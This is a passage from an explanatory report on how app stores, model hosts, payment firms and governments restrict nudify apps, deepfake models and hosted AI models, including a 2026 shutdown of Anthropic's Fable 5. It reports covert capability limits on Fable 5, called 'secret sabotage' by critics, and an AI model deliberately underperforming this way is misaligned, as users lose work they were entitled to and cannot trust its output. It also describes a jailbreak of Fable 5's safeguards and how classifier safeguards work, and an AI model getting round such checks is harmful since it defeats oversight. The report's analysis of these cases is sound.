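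Another app in Apple's store, Uncensored AI, produced a topless picture of the woman in the test photo instead. The app, made by a developer in Tokyo, sent its users' photos to xAI, where Grok's technology altered them. The developer said he had no idea that Grok could produce anything so extreme, and he tightened his settings. xAI had fixed its own app but apparently had not applied the same limits to every business that paid to use its model. Apple would have to find those apps one at a time, whereas xAI could refuse such requests on its own servers, whichever app sent them.

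### Why small apps go and large ones stay

Apple's and Google's explanations apply to apps that hide what they do or that nobody has reported yet. They don't fit Grok, which was making the pictures in public while newspapers wrote about it. The companies more likely had reasons they have not given.

Removing X would have taken the app away from a very large number of people who used it for news or conversation, though most of them could still have used the website. X also had the engineers to fix the fault within days, so pressure short of removal had a reasonable chance of working. Apple had another reason for caution. xAI and X were already suing it, alleging that it favoured OpenAI's ChatGPT in the App Store, and expelling Grok would have given them a new argument. Visa had similar difficulty threatening the largest Chinese banks over counterfeit handbags.

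But the stores have removed large apps. Apple removed Tumblr in 2018 over images of child abuse, and the app returned after Tumblr announced a ban on adult content. In January 2025 both stores removed TikTok from their American storefronts because Congress had passed a law that exposed them to fines of $5,000 for each user who kept access. The app came back the following month, after the new administration assured the companies that it would not enforce the law. Apple and Google seem willing to remove even a huge app if a statute names it and the fines for keeping it are high enough, whereas the senators could only send a letter.

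### Competition law opens the gate

Some officials want Apple and Google to exclude more apps, while others are trying to reduce the companies' power to exclude any. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which has applied to Apple since March 2024, requires it to allow rival app stores on iPhones in the EU. Apple still checks every app for malware and fraud, but its rules on taste and decency apply only in its own store. In February 2025 a rival store began offering Hot Tub, an app for browsing pornography, and Apple complained that the law had forced it to allow the app on iPhones.

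Apple's warning has some merit. A rival store could serve most people looking for a banned app even if few ordinary customers used it. But European regulators can reach the company behind such a store, unlike the operators of many websites. Apple's own record on nudify apps also weakens its claim that exclusive control keeps users safe. For now, most people are unlikely to make the effort to find and install a second store.

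*Epic v. Apple*, a lawsuit by the maker of the game Fortnite, has weakened Apple's control over payments. In 2021 an American judge ordered Apple to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying. In April 2025 she found that Apple had wilfully disobeyed and barred it from taking any commission on those purchases. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December, but said Apple could seek some fee. Apple can still reject apps, but the rulings mean that a nudify developer can take subscriptions on a website, where Apple neither processes nor sees the payments. That would weaken an argument like Chiu's.

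Google, by contrast, has been tightening its control over Android. In August 2025 it announced that developers would have to verify their identity before people could install their apps on most Android phones, even from outside Google Play. The rule was set to start in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, with other countries to follow from 2027. Google later promised to let experienced users bypass it. This know-your-customer check on developers would extend Google's reach to apps it does not distribute, which is also why opponents dislike it.

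### Age checks lean on it

Texas and Utah both passed laws in 2025 that require app stores to establish each user's age group and share it with app developers. The stores must also link a child's account to a parent's and get the parent's consent before the child downloads an app or buys anything in it. This approach appeals to legislators because two companies can carry out these checks for nearly every phone, while thousands of developers would otherwise have to do so separately.

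A federal judge blocked the Texas law nine days before it was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. The judge compared it to making a bookshop check every customer's age at the door and ask parents to approve each book. Texas appealed. Utah's law, as enacted, applies the stores' main duties from 6 May 2026 and lets families sue from 31 December. Gadget Review's *How Apple and Google Are Profiting From Non-Consensual AI Abuse Apps* reports that campaigners sent the stores a new letter about nudify apps as such laws were taking effect, after two warnings from attorneys general had achieved little.

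These laws would probably have caught fewer nudify apps than their supporters hope. Developers supply the information that determines an app's age rating. The October researchers found a face-swapping app rated for ages four and up whose icon showed a sex act. Posing as a 13-year-old with parental controls on, they could still get 24 nudify apps from Apple and 51 from Google, according to 商傳媒. They also took out a subscription without any notice reaching the linked parent account. Better consent screens would fix the missing notice, but a parent who sees a cheerful photo editor rated for small children is likely to approve it. A teenager whose parent says no can still open a nudify website in the phone's browser, where the app store's consent rules don't apply.

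## Civitai and the image models that moved elsewhere

A nudify app usually depends on a developer's server, but people with a good enough computer can make the same pictures without the app. They need an open-weight image model and, to depict a particular person reliably, a small extra file trained on photographs of that person. Until May 2025, the obvious place to find these files was Civitai, an American website where users share image models. Then Civitai lost its card payments and banned every model of a real person, and thousands of the banned files appeared on Hugging Face, a much larger company that hosts AI models of all kinds.

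### How a small file adds a face

An image model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux can draw people in general and perhaps some very famous faces, but it can't draw a recognizable likeness of most individuals. Retraining the whole model to add one face would take a lot of computing power. A method that needs less computing power, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains a correction to add to them.

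The parameters form large tables of numbers. The adapted model replaces a table W with W + BA, where B and A are narrow tables whose product is the same size as W. If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it holds 9 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 96,000, about 1% as many. The file that stores B and A, called an adapter, is small and easy to copy, and anyone who has the base model can use it.

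Most adapters add things like a drawing style or a cartoon character rather than depict real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports model descriptions and online guides saying that an adapter depicting a real person can be made from about 20 photographs in as little as 15 minutes on a consumer computer. The paper did not test this, but if it is even roughly right, a person with some skill can replace a deleted adapter in an evening.

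People who lack the skill to make a model need to find a finished one, and Civitai made that easy. Uploaders usually named each model after the person it depicted, tagged it and posted sample images. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that the site had about 3 million registered users and 12–13 million visitors a month by November 2024.

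### Almost 35,000 models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues collected the records of all 34,439 Civitai models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. These models had 14.9 million downloads in total. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) found a similar number in their own copy of the site's records, where models of particular people made up about 15% of roughly 221,000 adapters, or about 33,000.

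The label "celebrity" was loose enough to include a woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one a man and two groups.

Hawkins and colleagues compared Civitai with Hugging Face by manually checking the names and descriptions of 15,349 fairly popular versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux. They found 1,884 models of identifiable people on Civitai, about 90% of the total, and 197 on Hugging Face. Of these models, 96% depicted women. Controls on Civitai could therefore have covered most of the public models of real people, although the researchers could not count files shared in private groups.

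These figures measure supply. Download counts don't show how many people used the models or how many images they made, since one user may download hundreds of files and one file can produce any number of images. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, and inferred sexual purpose from the uploaders' words. About 5,000 of the 34,439 models had the tag "sexy" and only 77 had the tag "nude", but uploaders had good reason to avoid explicit labels because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people.

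Civitai also let users post bounties, which are paid requests for others to make something. Ghosh and colleagues examined 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. Most were for adapters, which the buyer could reuse, and about half involved adult content. The researchers confirmed 323 requests to depict real people, including 289 to depict women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, though a buyer could make sexual pictures with an adapter requested in innocent terms. Bounties paid an average of $5 to $6, not counting any payments that users arranged in the comments.

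In August 2024 Civitai banned bounties for depictions of real people. The requests continued, and some were still on the site when Ghosh and colleagues wrote their paper. A standard notice against sexual images of real people was missing from 10 of the 24 openly sexual requests. This is evidence of weak enforcement, but only of a narrow rule that Civitai had adopted on its own. The data end four months before the site-wide ban, so they can't be used to judge how well that ban worked.

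### Why a model is harder to judge than a picture

Gorwa and Veale (2024) argue in *Moderating model marketplaces* that models are harder to govern than ordinary uploads because they can contain objectionable material and are also tools with many uses. A moderator can look at a picture and see whether it is sexual, but an adapter for generating an actor's face contains no finished picture, and the same file can help produce a birthday card or pornography.

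One of their cases is GPT-4chan, a text model that the researcher Yannic Kilcher trained in 2022 on posts from a notoriously hateful internet forum. Kilcher had it post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no policy for such a case. The company's chief executive first suggested the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let people run it with a click. Staff later blocked access altogether. A user objected that a model is a tool, and Gorwa and Veale acknowledge that researchers could use such a model to study how to detect abuse.

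With image models, abuse may become possible only when a user combines two files at home. One is an adapter that supplies a person's face, and the other is a base model that someone has trained on pornography. Civitai's original rules handled this badly because they covered the sample images on a model's page, so an adapter could stay if its samples showed the person fully dressed.

If a platform bans all models of real people, its moderators don't have to guess what users will do with a model. They only have to decide whether it depicts a real person. But the ban also covers parody and harmless portraits. For example, Civitai deleted two models of Vladimir Putin, whom people might well want to parody.

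### Civitai loses its card payments

Civitai had little commercial reason to adopt such a ban, since the models attracted visitors and the site earned money by selling "Buzz", a virtual currency for generating images. But according to Civitai (2025), payment firms told the company in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose its payment processing.

Civitai tried more limited restrictions. That spring it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. It also stopped people earning money from content that depicted real people and made that content harder to find.

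These concessions did not satisfy the processor. On 20 May Civitai announced that card payments would stop on the 23rd. An update to its *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) says the processor left a day early without warning. LA Weekly attributed the decision to the processor's discomfort with explicit AI-generated material.

On 22 May, the day card payments stopped working, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, including innocent ones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to be complete that week. Civitai also cited new AI regulation in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, so pressure from payment firms was probably not the only cause.

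Civitai says the payment firms' demand was aimed at pornography in general, including pictures of people who don't exist. The women in the "Celebrity" models benefited because Civitai gave up those models while trying to keep the rest of its adult content. Another company might have chosen differently. Payment firms can force a website to change quickly, but they choose their demands to protect themselves, so those demands may not address the worst harm.

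### Five thousand files on Hugging Face

Civitai's users expected the ban. They had begun to organise on Discord, a chat service, earlier in May, when the site started changing its rules under pressure from payment processors. Civitai then gave uploaders a short period to retrieve their files, which made it easier for users to archive the models. These users downloaded models and uploaded them again to Hugging Face, some with software that moved them in batches.

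In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of the banned models were on Hugging Face. The archivists had given them generic names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity there would not find them. They had also built a separate website where users could look up a deleted Civitai model and follow a link to the copy.

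Wagner and Cetinic had found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so about a tenth of the files are known to have reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. That share is a poor guide to how much use moved elsewhere. The copies could satisfy most of the demand if the archivists saved the most popular models first, or very little if few people knew about the separate website. The data on Civitai downloads were collected before the ban, and there seems to be no comparable count for the copies.

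Hugging Face was slow to act. It did not answer 404 Media's questions, and the models were still up more than a week later, when Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported on them. One produced sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. Hugging Face's head of communications invited people to report violations. After Transformer sent a list of links, the company removed some models but left others. As of 24 July, it had not banned the few users who had uploaded much of the collection. Apple and Google had similarly removed nudify apps after journalists or researchers found them.

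404 Media noted that Hugging Face's rules did not explicitly forbid models of real people. But Hawkins and colleagues quote a rule against content published without the consent of the people it represents, and they thought all the models of real people they found there probably broke it. The sexual model of the teenage-looking actress broke the rules however they are read.

Finding exact copies was not especially difficult either. Civitai had recorded a hash for every file, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and Wagner and Cetinic had a list of the deleted models' hashes. Identical files have the same hash whatever their names, so Hugging Face could have checked uploads against the list. Civitai itself now refuses copies of another creator's model, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026). A determined uploader could get around hash matching, because even a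 slight change to a file gives it a new hash, but it would have stopped people from moving Civitai's files over unchanged in bulk.

The ban made these models much less visible. Before May 2025, anyone curious could type a name into Civitai and see sample pictures. Afterwards, they had to know that an archive existed and where to search it. The British piracy blocks suggest that this extra effort deters casual users. It would have done little to deter the people on Discord, and neither Civitai nor Hugging Face could do anything about the millions of copies users had already downloaded.

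How much abuse the ban prevented is unknown. Measuring it would require counts of new sexual images of the people concerned, before and after May 2025, or a survey of what former users did next. It would also help to know how often the models had produced sexual images before the ban, which neither website can track once someone has downloaded a model.

### Paying for Civitai without cards

Tensor.Art, a commercial rival to Civitai for sharing and running image models, was a less reliable place to move models than Hugging Face. It had let people import their models from Civitai, but in July 2025 it switched that feature off and "temporarily" restricted pornographic content and content based on real celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* and a fuller copy of the article. Tensor.Art blamed mandatory requirements from credit card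 organisations and said the import feature had drawn it into the controversy over Civitai.

This resembles what happened to vDOS, the attack-for-hire service, when its first replacements for PayPal also dropped it. Payment firms can follow a trade from one commercial site to another as long as each site needs card payments. Hugging Face needs them too, but celebrity adapters are a tiny fraction of the more than one million models it hosts, and it does not depend on selling pornography. A payment firm would have less reason to investigate it and much more to lose by cutting it off.

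After card payments stopped, Civitai survived on gift cards and cryptocurrency. By Civitai's own figures, the number of people buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September. This may overstate the loss of paying customers, because the company had urged people before the cutoff to prepay for a year. Still, alternative payments did not replace cards for most buyers in the first few months.

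In October 2025 card payments returned through the processor Stripe, but only on Civitai Green, a separate version of the site without adult content. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026), a competitor's marketing page, says that Civitai completed the separation in April 2026 by moving its adult community to civitai.red, where users pay only in cryptocurrency. Civitai's release notes from November 2026 confirm that the two sites exist and that a model can have a different title, description and cover on each, although its files and download counts are shared. The company checks the model's civitai.com page for mature content, but the file offered there may be the same one that users download from civitai.red.

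The ban on depicting real people was supposed to help Civitai find a new card processor, but the site never regained card payments for adult content. DeepSeek, by contrast, got its app back into Korean app stores after making changes. A website that expects to stay cut off whatever it does has less reason to agree to the next demand.

Civitai drew roughly that conclusion. In the October post, it announced a plan for software that would let thousands of communities run their own versions of the site, so that no payment firm or government could shut them all down. The company was still running its own sites in November 2026. If it carried out the plan, a regulator would face many small hosts and could no longer get 50,000 models removed by pressuring one company.

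### After MrDeepFakes closed

MrDeepFakes was a website where people posted and traded fake pornographic videos, mostly of famous women. It closed permanently in May 2025, after a critical service provider withdrew. Days earlier, Congress had passed a law against sharing intimate images without consent, but nobody has established that the law caused the closure.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) tracked activity on three other websites over a year that included the closure of MrDeepFakes. On one, activity surged in March, before the closure, perhaps because users were watching the legislation and moving early. On 4chan and the third site, it rose only afterwards. All three recorded more posts and contributors during the year than MrDeepFakes had in its seven years.

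This is strong evidence that the closure did not stop the trade from growing, but weaker evidence about where MrDeepFakes' users went. Image models had become better and easier to adapt since the release of Flux in August 2024, so the other sites might have grown just as fast if MrDeepFakes had stayed open. To estimate displacement, researchers would need either accounts they could match across the sites or a good estimate of how much the other sites would have grown anyway.

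An earlier ban gives some reason for pessimism. MrDeepFakes opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018. The ban moved the activity from a general-interest website to one dedicated to deepfakes, which stayed open for seven years.

Some of the trade now takes place on ordinary commercial websites. In *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*, Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman found 593 advertisements for sexually explicit AI services on Fiverr, a site where freelancers sell services such as logo design. About 75% of the sellers had joined in 2025, compared with 28% of sellers in ordinary categories. The researchers did not trace anyone from MrDeepFakes, and many of the sellers offered invented characters for sites such as OnlyFans. Some sellers must also have joined before May.

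But 83% of the advertisements offered features that could produce deepfakes, such as face swaps, and 21% offered to train a custom model. Sellers who named their tools mentioned Stable Diffusion far more often than Midjourney or DALL-E, whose providers host the models and can refuse requests. Someone who can't find a deleted adapter and doesn't know how to make one can hire a freelancer to train a replacement. Fiverr forbids these services and handles the payments, so it is also a gatekeeper, and it has the same problem of finding the sellers among millions of legitimate customers.

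## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Civitai's users could keep copies of the banned models, but users of Claude Fable 5 could not, because its American developer, Anthropic, offered it only as a hosted model on its own service and those of a few cloud partners. When the US government objected to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, in June 2026, Anthropic withdrew both worldwide within hours.

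### Three days online, nineteen days off

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked many requests about computer security. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that find and fix flaws in important software.

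A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order asking AI companies for early access to their models. *Trump signs AI order after delay* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the review period was 30 days, cut from 90 in an earlier version, and that companies could decline. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

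On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He ordered the company not to provide either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

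Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5, which had been online for three days before the shutdown, returned the next day after nineteen days offline.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for these and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work beside them and a large allocation of computing power, though no statute required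 any of this.

### Two accounts of the danger

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of getting past some of Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Anthropic's account and the government's, which came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that the technique could make a cyber weapon operable, and that officials imposed the controls reluctantly after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Officials were separately worried that Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. If Sacks was right about the jailbreak, a public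 hearing would have given attackers weeks to use it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on the day of the shutdown, described the jailbreak as narrow and the flaws it had exposed as minor and already known. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic thought that no provider could prevent every narrow jailbreak, and that requiring every company to withdraw a model over one would stop almost all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

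Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Three of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic had not mentioned in its first statement. Anthropic compared eight models on this task, and all of them could do it. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot's open-weight K2 series.

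This is the most specific evidence either side has published, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. The Commerce Department published neither Amazon's report nor any evaluation of its own. Anthropic says the department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old ones warranted an emergency order.

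If Anthropic's tests are right, the order shut down Fable 5 completely but did very little to restrict the ability that had prompted it, since anyone could get the same help from an older or downloadable model. The argument for a shutdown would be much stronger if the jailbreak had unlocked the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

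### Is an answer an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a general rule would need. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had also never used its power under the 2018 Export Control Reform Act to restrict emerging technologies in this way.

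Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter restricted foreign nationals of every country, although the regulation he relied on concerned military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela.

To restrict foreigners inside the United States, the department also needed the deemed-export rule. The rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner there as exporting it to that person's country. An engineer who shows controlled chip designs to a Canadian colleague in California may therefore have exported them to Canada. The dispute is over whether a company "releases" a model when it lets someone use it.

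The Harvard essay argues that letting someone use a hosted model probably does not count as releasing its technology, because the user sends a request and receives an answer without ever seeing the model's weights or source code. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access alone is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

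Commerce might reply that a user can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The essay compares this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which computers run. Sharing object code doesn't count as a release, even though someone with enough patience can reconstruct the source code from it. So it would be strange to count every conversation with a model as a release because a user could laboriously copy the model's abilities.

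Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is less dismissive of the government's case. He considers three things that it might have been trying to control:

- The model's weights are clearly technology, but they never leave the provider's servers. Controlling them would restrict Anthropic's foreign employees and have no effect on ordinary users.
- Some of the model's answers might count as technology too. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and those items include some tools for cyberattacks.
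- Access to the running model is the most doubtful candidate. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend them to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that its members thought existing law fell short.

On this view, the government could defend a ban on all foreign access only as a precaution against dangerous answers, and it would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate. The Harvard essay objects that the letter named the models rather than any kind of answer, and that answers nobody has requested yet don't exist. The argument based on the models' answers still seems to be the government's best, but it supports a ban on helping with cyberattacks much better than a ban on helping a Canadian draft a contract.

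The first customer to sue, Legion LegalTech, was in roughly that position. The Californian company makes drafting software for lawyers and employed Canadian programmers who worked from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion also argued that the models and their answers were "informational materials", which an older law on economic sanctions protects from such controls.

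The government lifted the order a week later. No court appears to have ruled on Legion's claims, and once Fable 5 was back online, Legion would have struggled to show that it still needed a ruling. The Commerce Department can therefore send another such letter even if no court has decided whether the first was lawful.

Two Republican and two Democratic members of the House had also written to Lutnick. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether he had followed the consultation process that the 2018 law requires, whether open-weight models had the same ability, and who would decide when to restore access. Their questions show how little anyone outside the negotiations knew about the standard Anthropic had to meet.

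### What the provider controls on an ordinary day

Providers of hosted models usually act on individual requests or accounts, and hardly ever withdraw a model completely. Anthropic trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and responses in real time. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a weaker Claude model answers instead. Anthropic also searches past conversations for patterns of misuse. For Fable 5, it started keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a change it admits hurt it with customers.

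Classifiers have trouble with requests that are nearly always innocent. Anthropic deliberately blocks many of these as a "safety margin", and it made the margin for Fable 5 larger than for any earlier model. The new classifier it trained during the shutdown blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts routine programming more often.

An example with invented numbers shows why such mistakes are so common. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests but also flags 1% of innocent ones. Out of a million requests, it would flag 99 harmful ones and 9,999 innocent ones, so about 99% of the flagged requests would be innocent. Passing those requests to a weaker model is a much milder response than banning the users who sent them, so a provider can do it far more often.

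Fable 5's biology safeguards still limit some legitimate users considerably. Anthropic acknowledged in a post about the safeguards that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because it passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. The company planned to give vetted researchers fuller access.

Project Glasswing already works this way for computer security. It grew from about 50 organisations to 200 in May 2026, and Anthropic reported that the first 50 had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But vetting organisations doesn't guarantee control over who uses the model. A few members of a private online chat group reportedly gained access to the first Mythos model on the day Anthropic announced it in April, using details from another company's data breach.

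Providers also exclude whole countries. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has refused companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve. Customers can evade these bans. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. A provider can use an internet address or a payment card to guess a customer's location, but the customer can hide the address with a VPN and get a card through an intermediary.

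Nationality is even harder to establish, because a French engineer in Boston looks like any other customer there. Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans in June with a know-your-customer check on every user. But it would have had to collect identity documents from an enormous number of people, most of whom only wanted help with their work. Businesses would also have needed their own checks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a foreign contractor might reach a controlled model indirectly, through a sales or programming tool that automatically sends it requests.

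Users can't challenge a restriction they don't know about. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic was covertly limiting its usefulness for AI research. The day after the launch, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had dropped the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Ghosh and colleagues could study enforcement on Civitai because Civitai's bounties were public, but outsiders can't see the requests to a hosted model. They depend on the provider's reports or on users who notice that something is wrong.

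### Rules that rest on the same few firms

The June letter applied to one company. Several broader rules also depend on the companies that develop the most capable models:

| Rule | What it asks of developers | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 | Every developer except the six that signed |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Document the model; for the most powerful, also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents | People who only run a model, and most people who modify one |
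| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and report critical incidents | Developers of smaller models; those with less revenue have lighter duties |
| Remote Access Security Act, passed by the House | Get a licence before giving foreigners remote use of controlled technology | Anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer |

The accord's six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. On 3 December they agreed on the first deadlines with the administration's task force (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is voluntary, and it has no penalties for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech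 Giants Until Dec 31*).

The accord still has some force, because the companies know from Anthropic's experience that the government can do much worse than fine them. But it provides no information about how safely DeepSeek or Moonshot tests its models, and it leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, although Microsoft had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models before release.

The EU's rules are binding, and they apply to foreign companies that offer models in the EU. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stricter duties generally apply to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, even if the developer publishes the weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the change used more than a third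 of the original's computing power. Training an open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes far less computing power than that.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Its full set of duties applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and violations carry fines of up to $1 million each. The law requires developers to give the state information but does not let it stop a release.

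The federal government may also try to get such state laws struck down. In an order published in the Federal Register (2025), Trump promised action against "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws. In January 2026, the Justice Department set up a task force solely to challenge them, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*.

Congress has not passed a replacement. The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen the legal basis for a letter like Lutnick's but would not add the evidence standard or the appeal that Anthropic lacked. Another bill, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying the largest models unless they took part in a testing programme at the Energy Department.

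In practice, none of these rules reach a user who has downloaded a capable model and runs it privately. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions. The strictest controls therefore apply to models whose providers can already monitor and stop misuse.

### Fast, complete and easy to abuse

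The June order took effect faster and more completely than any other action in this history. Complaints to Visa got most merchant accounts closed within 30 days, and Kiwi Farms was back online eight weeks after Cloudflare dropped it. Fable 5 went offline in an evening, and nobody could restore it from a backup. If a hosted model were helping attackers in a way that no other model could, a government would want the power to shut it down this quickly and completely.

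The order was also blunt. It cut off security specialists who used the models to repair software, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which was still evaluating them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had weakened allies' cyber defences. A narrower response was possible, since Anthropic's eventual remedy was a classifier aimed at one technique. Sacks would answer that officials had asked for a fix and been refused.

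There were also reasons to suspect a political motive. In February and March the government had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the June order showed the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

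The courts have split over those earlier penalties. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the penalties were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's criticism, writing that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In a separate case in September, a divided appeals court in Washington found that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

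Neither ruling was about the June order, and some evidence suggests that the order was not simply revenge. The government lifted it in under three weeks. It also asked OpenAI, which had better relations with the administration, to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI complied. But the procedure would have offered little protection if the motive had been revenge. Lutnick issued the order in a confidential letter, without publishing a standard or his evidence, and Anthropic got it lifted by negotiating with the department that had imposed it.

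Anthropic had sued over the Pentagon's penalties, but it did not challenge the shutdown in court and instead thanked the administration for its partnership. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility from the government could have interfered with the sale. A company in that position may accept a legally doubtful order because winning a lawsuit would take longer than complying. Customers such as Legion have more reason to sue, but their cases can lose their purpose as soon as the company settles.

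Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models under a statute with a fair and transparent process, but such a process would take longer than an evening. A law could preserve most of the speed and make misuse harder by allowing an emergency order that expires after a few days unless officials show their evidence to a judge.

### Did customers leave?

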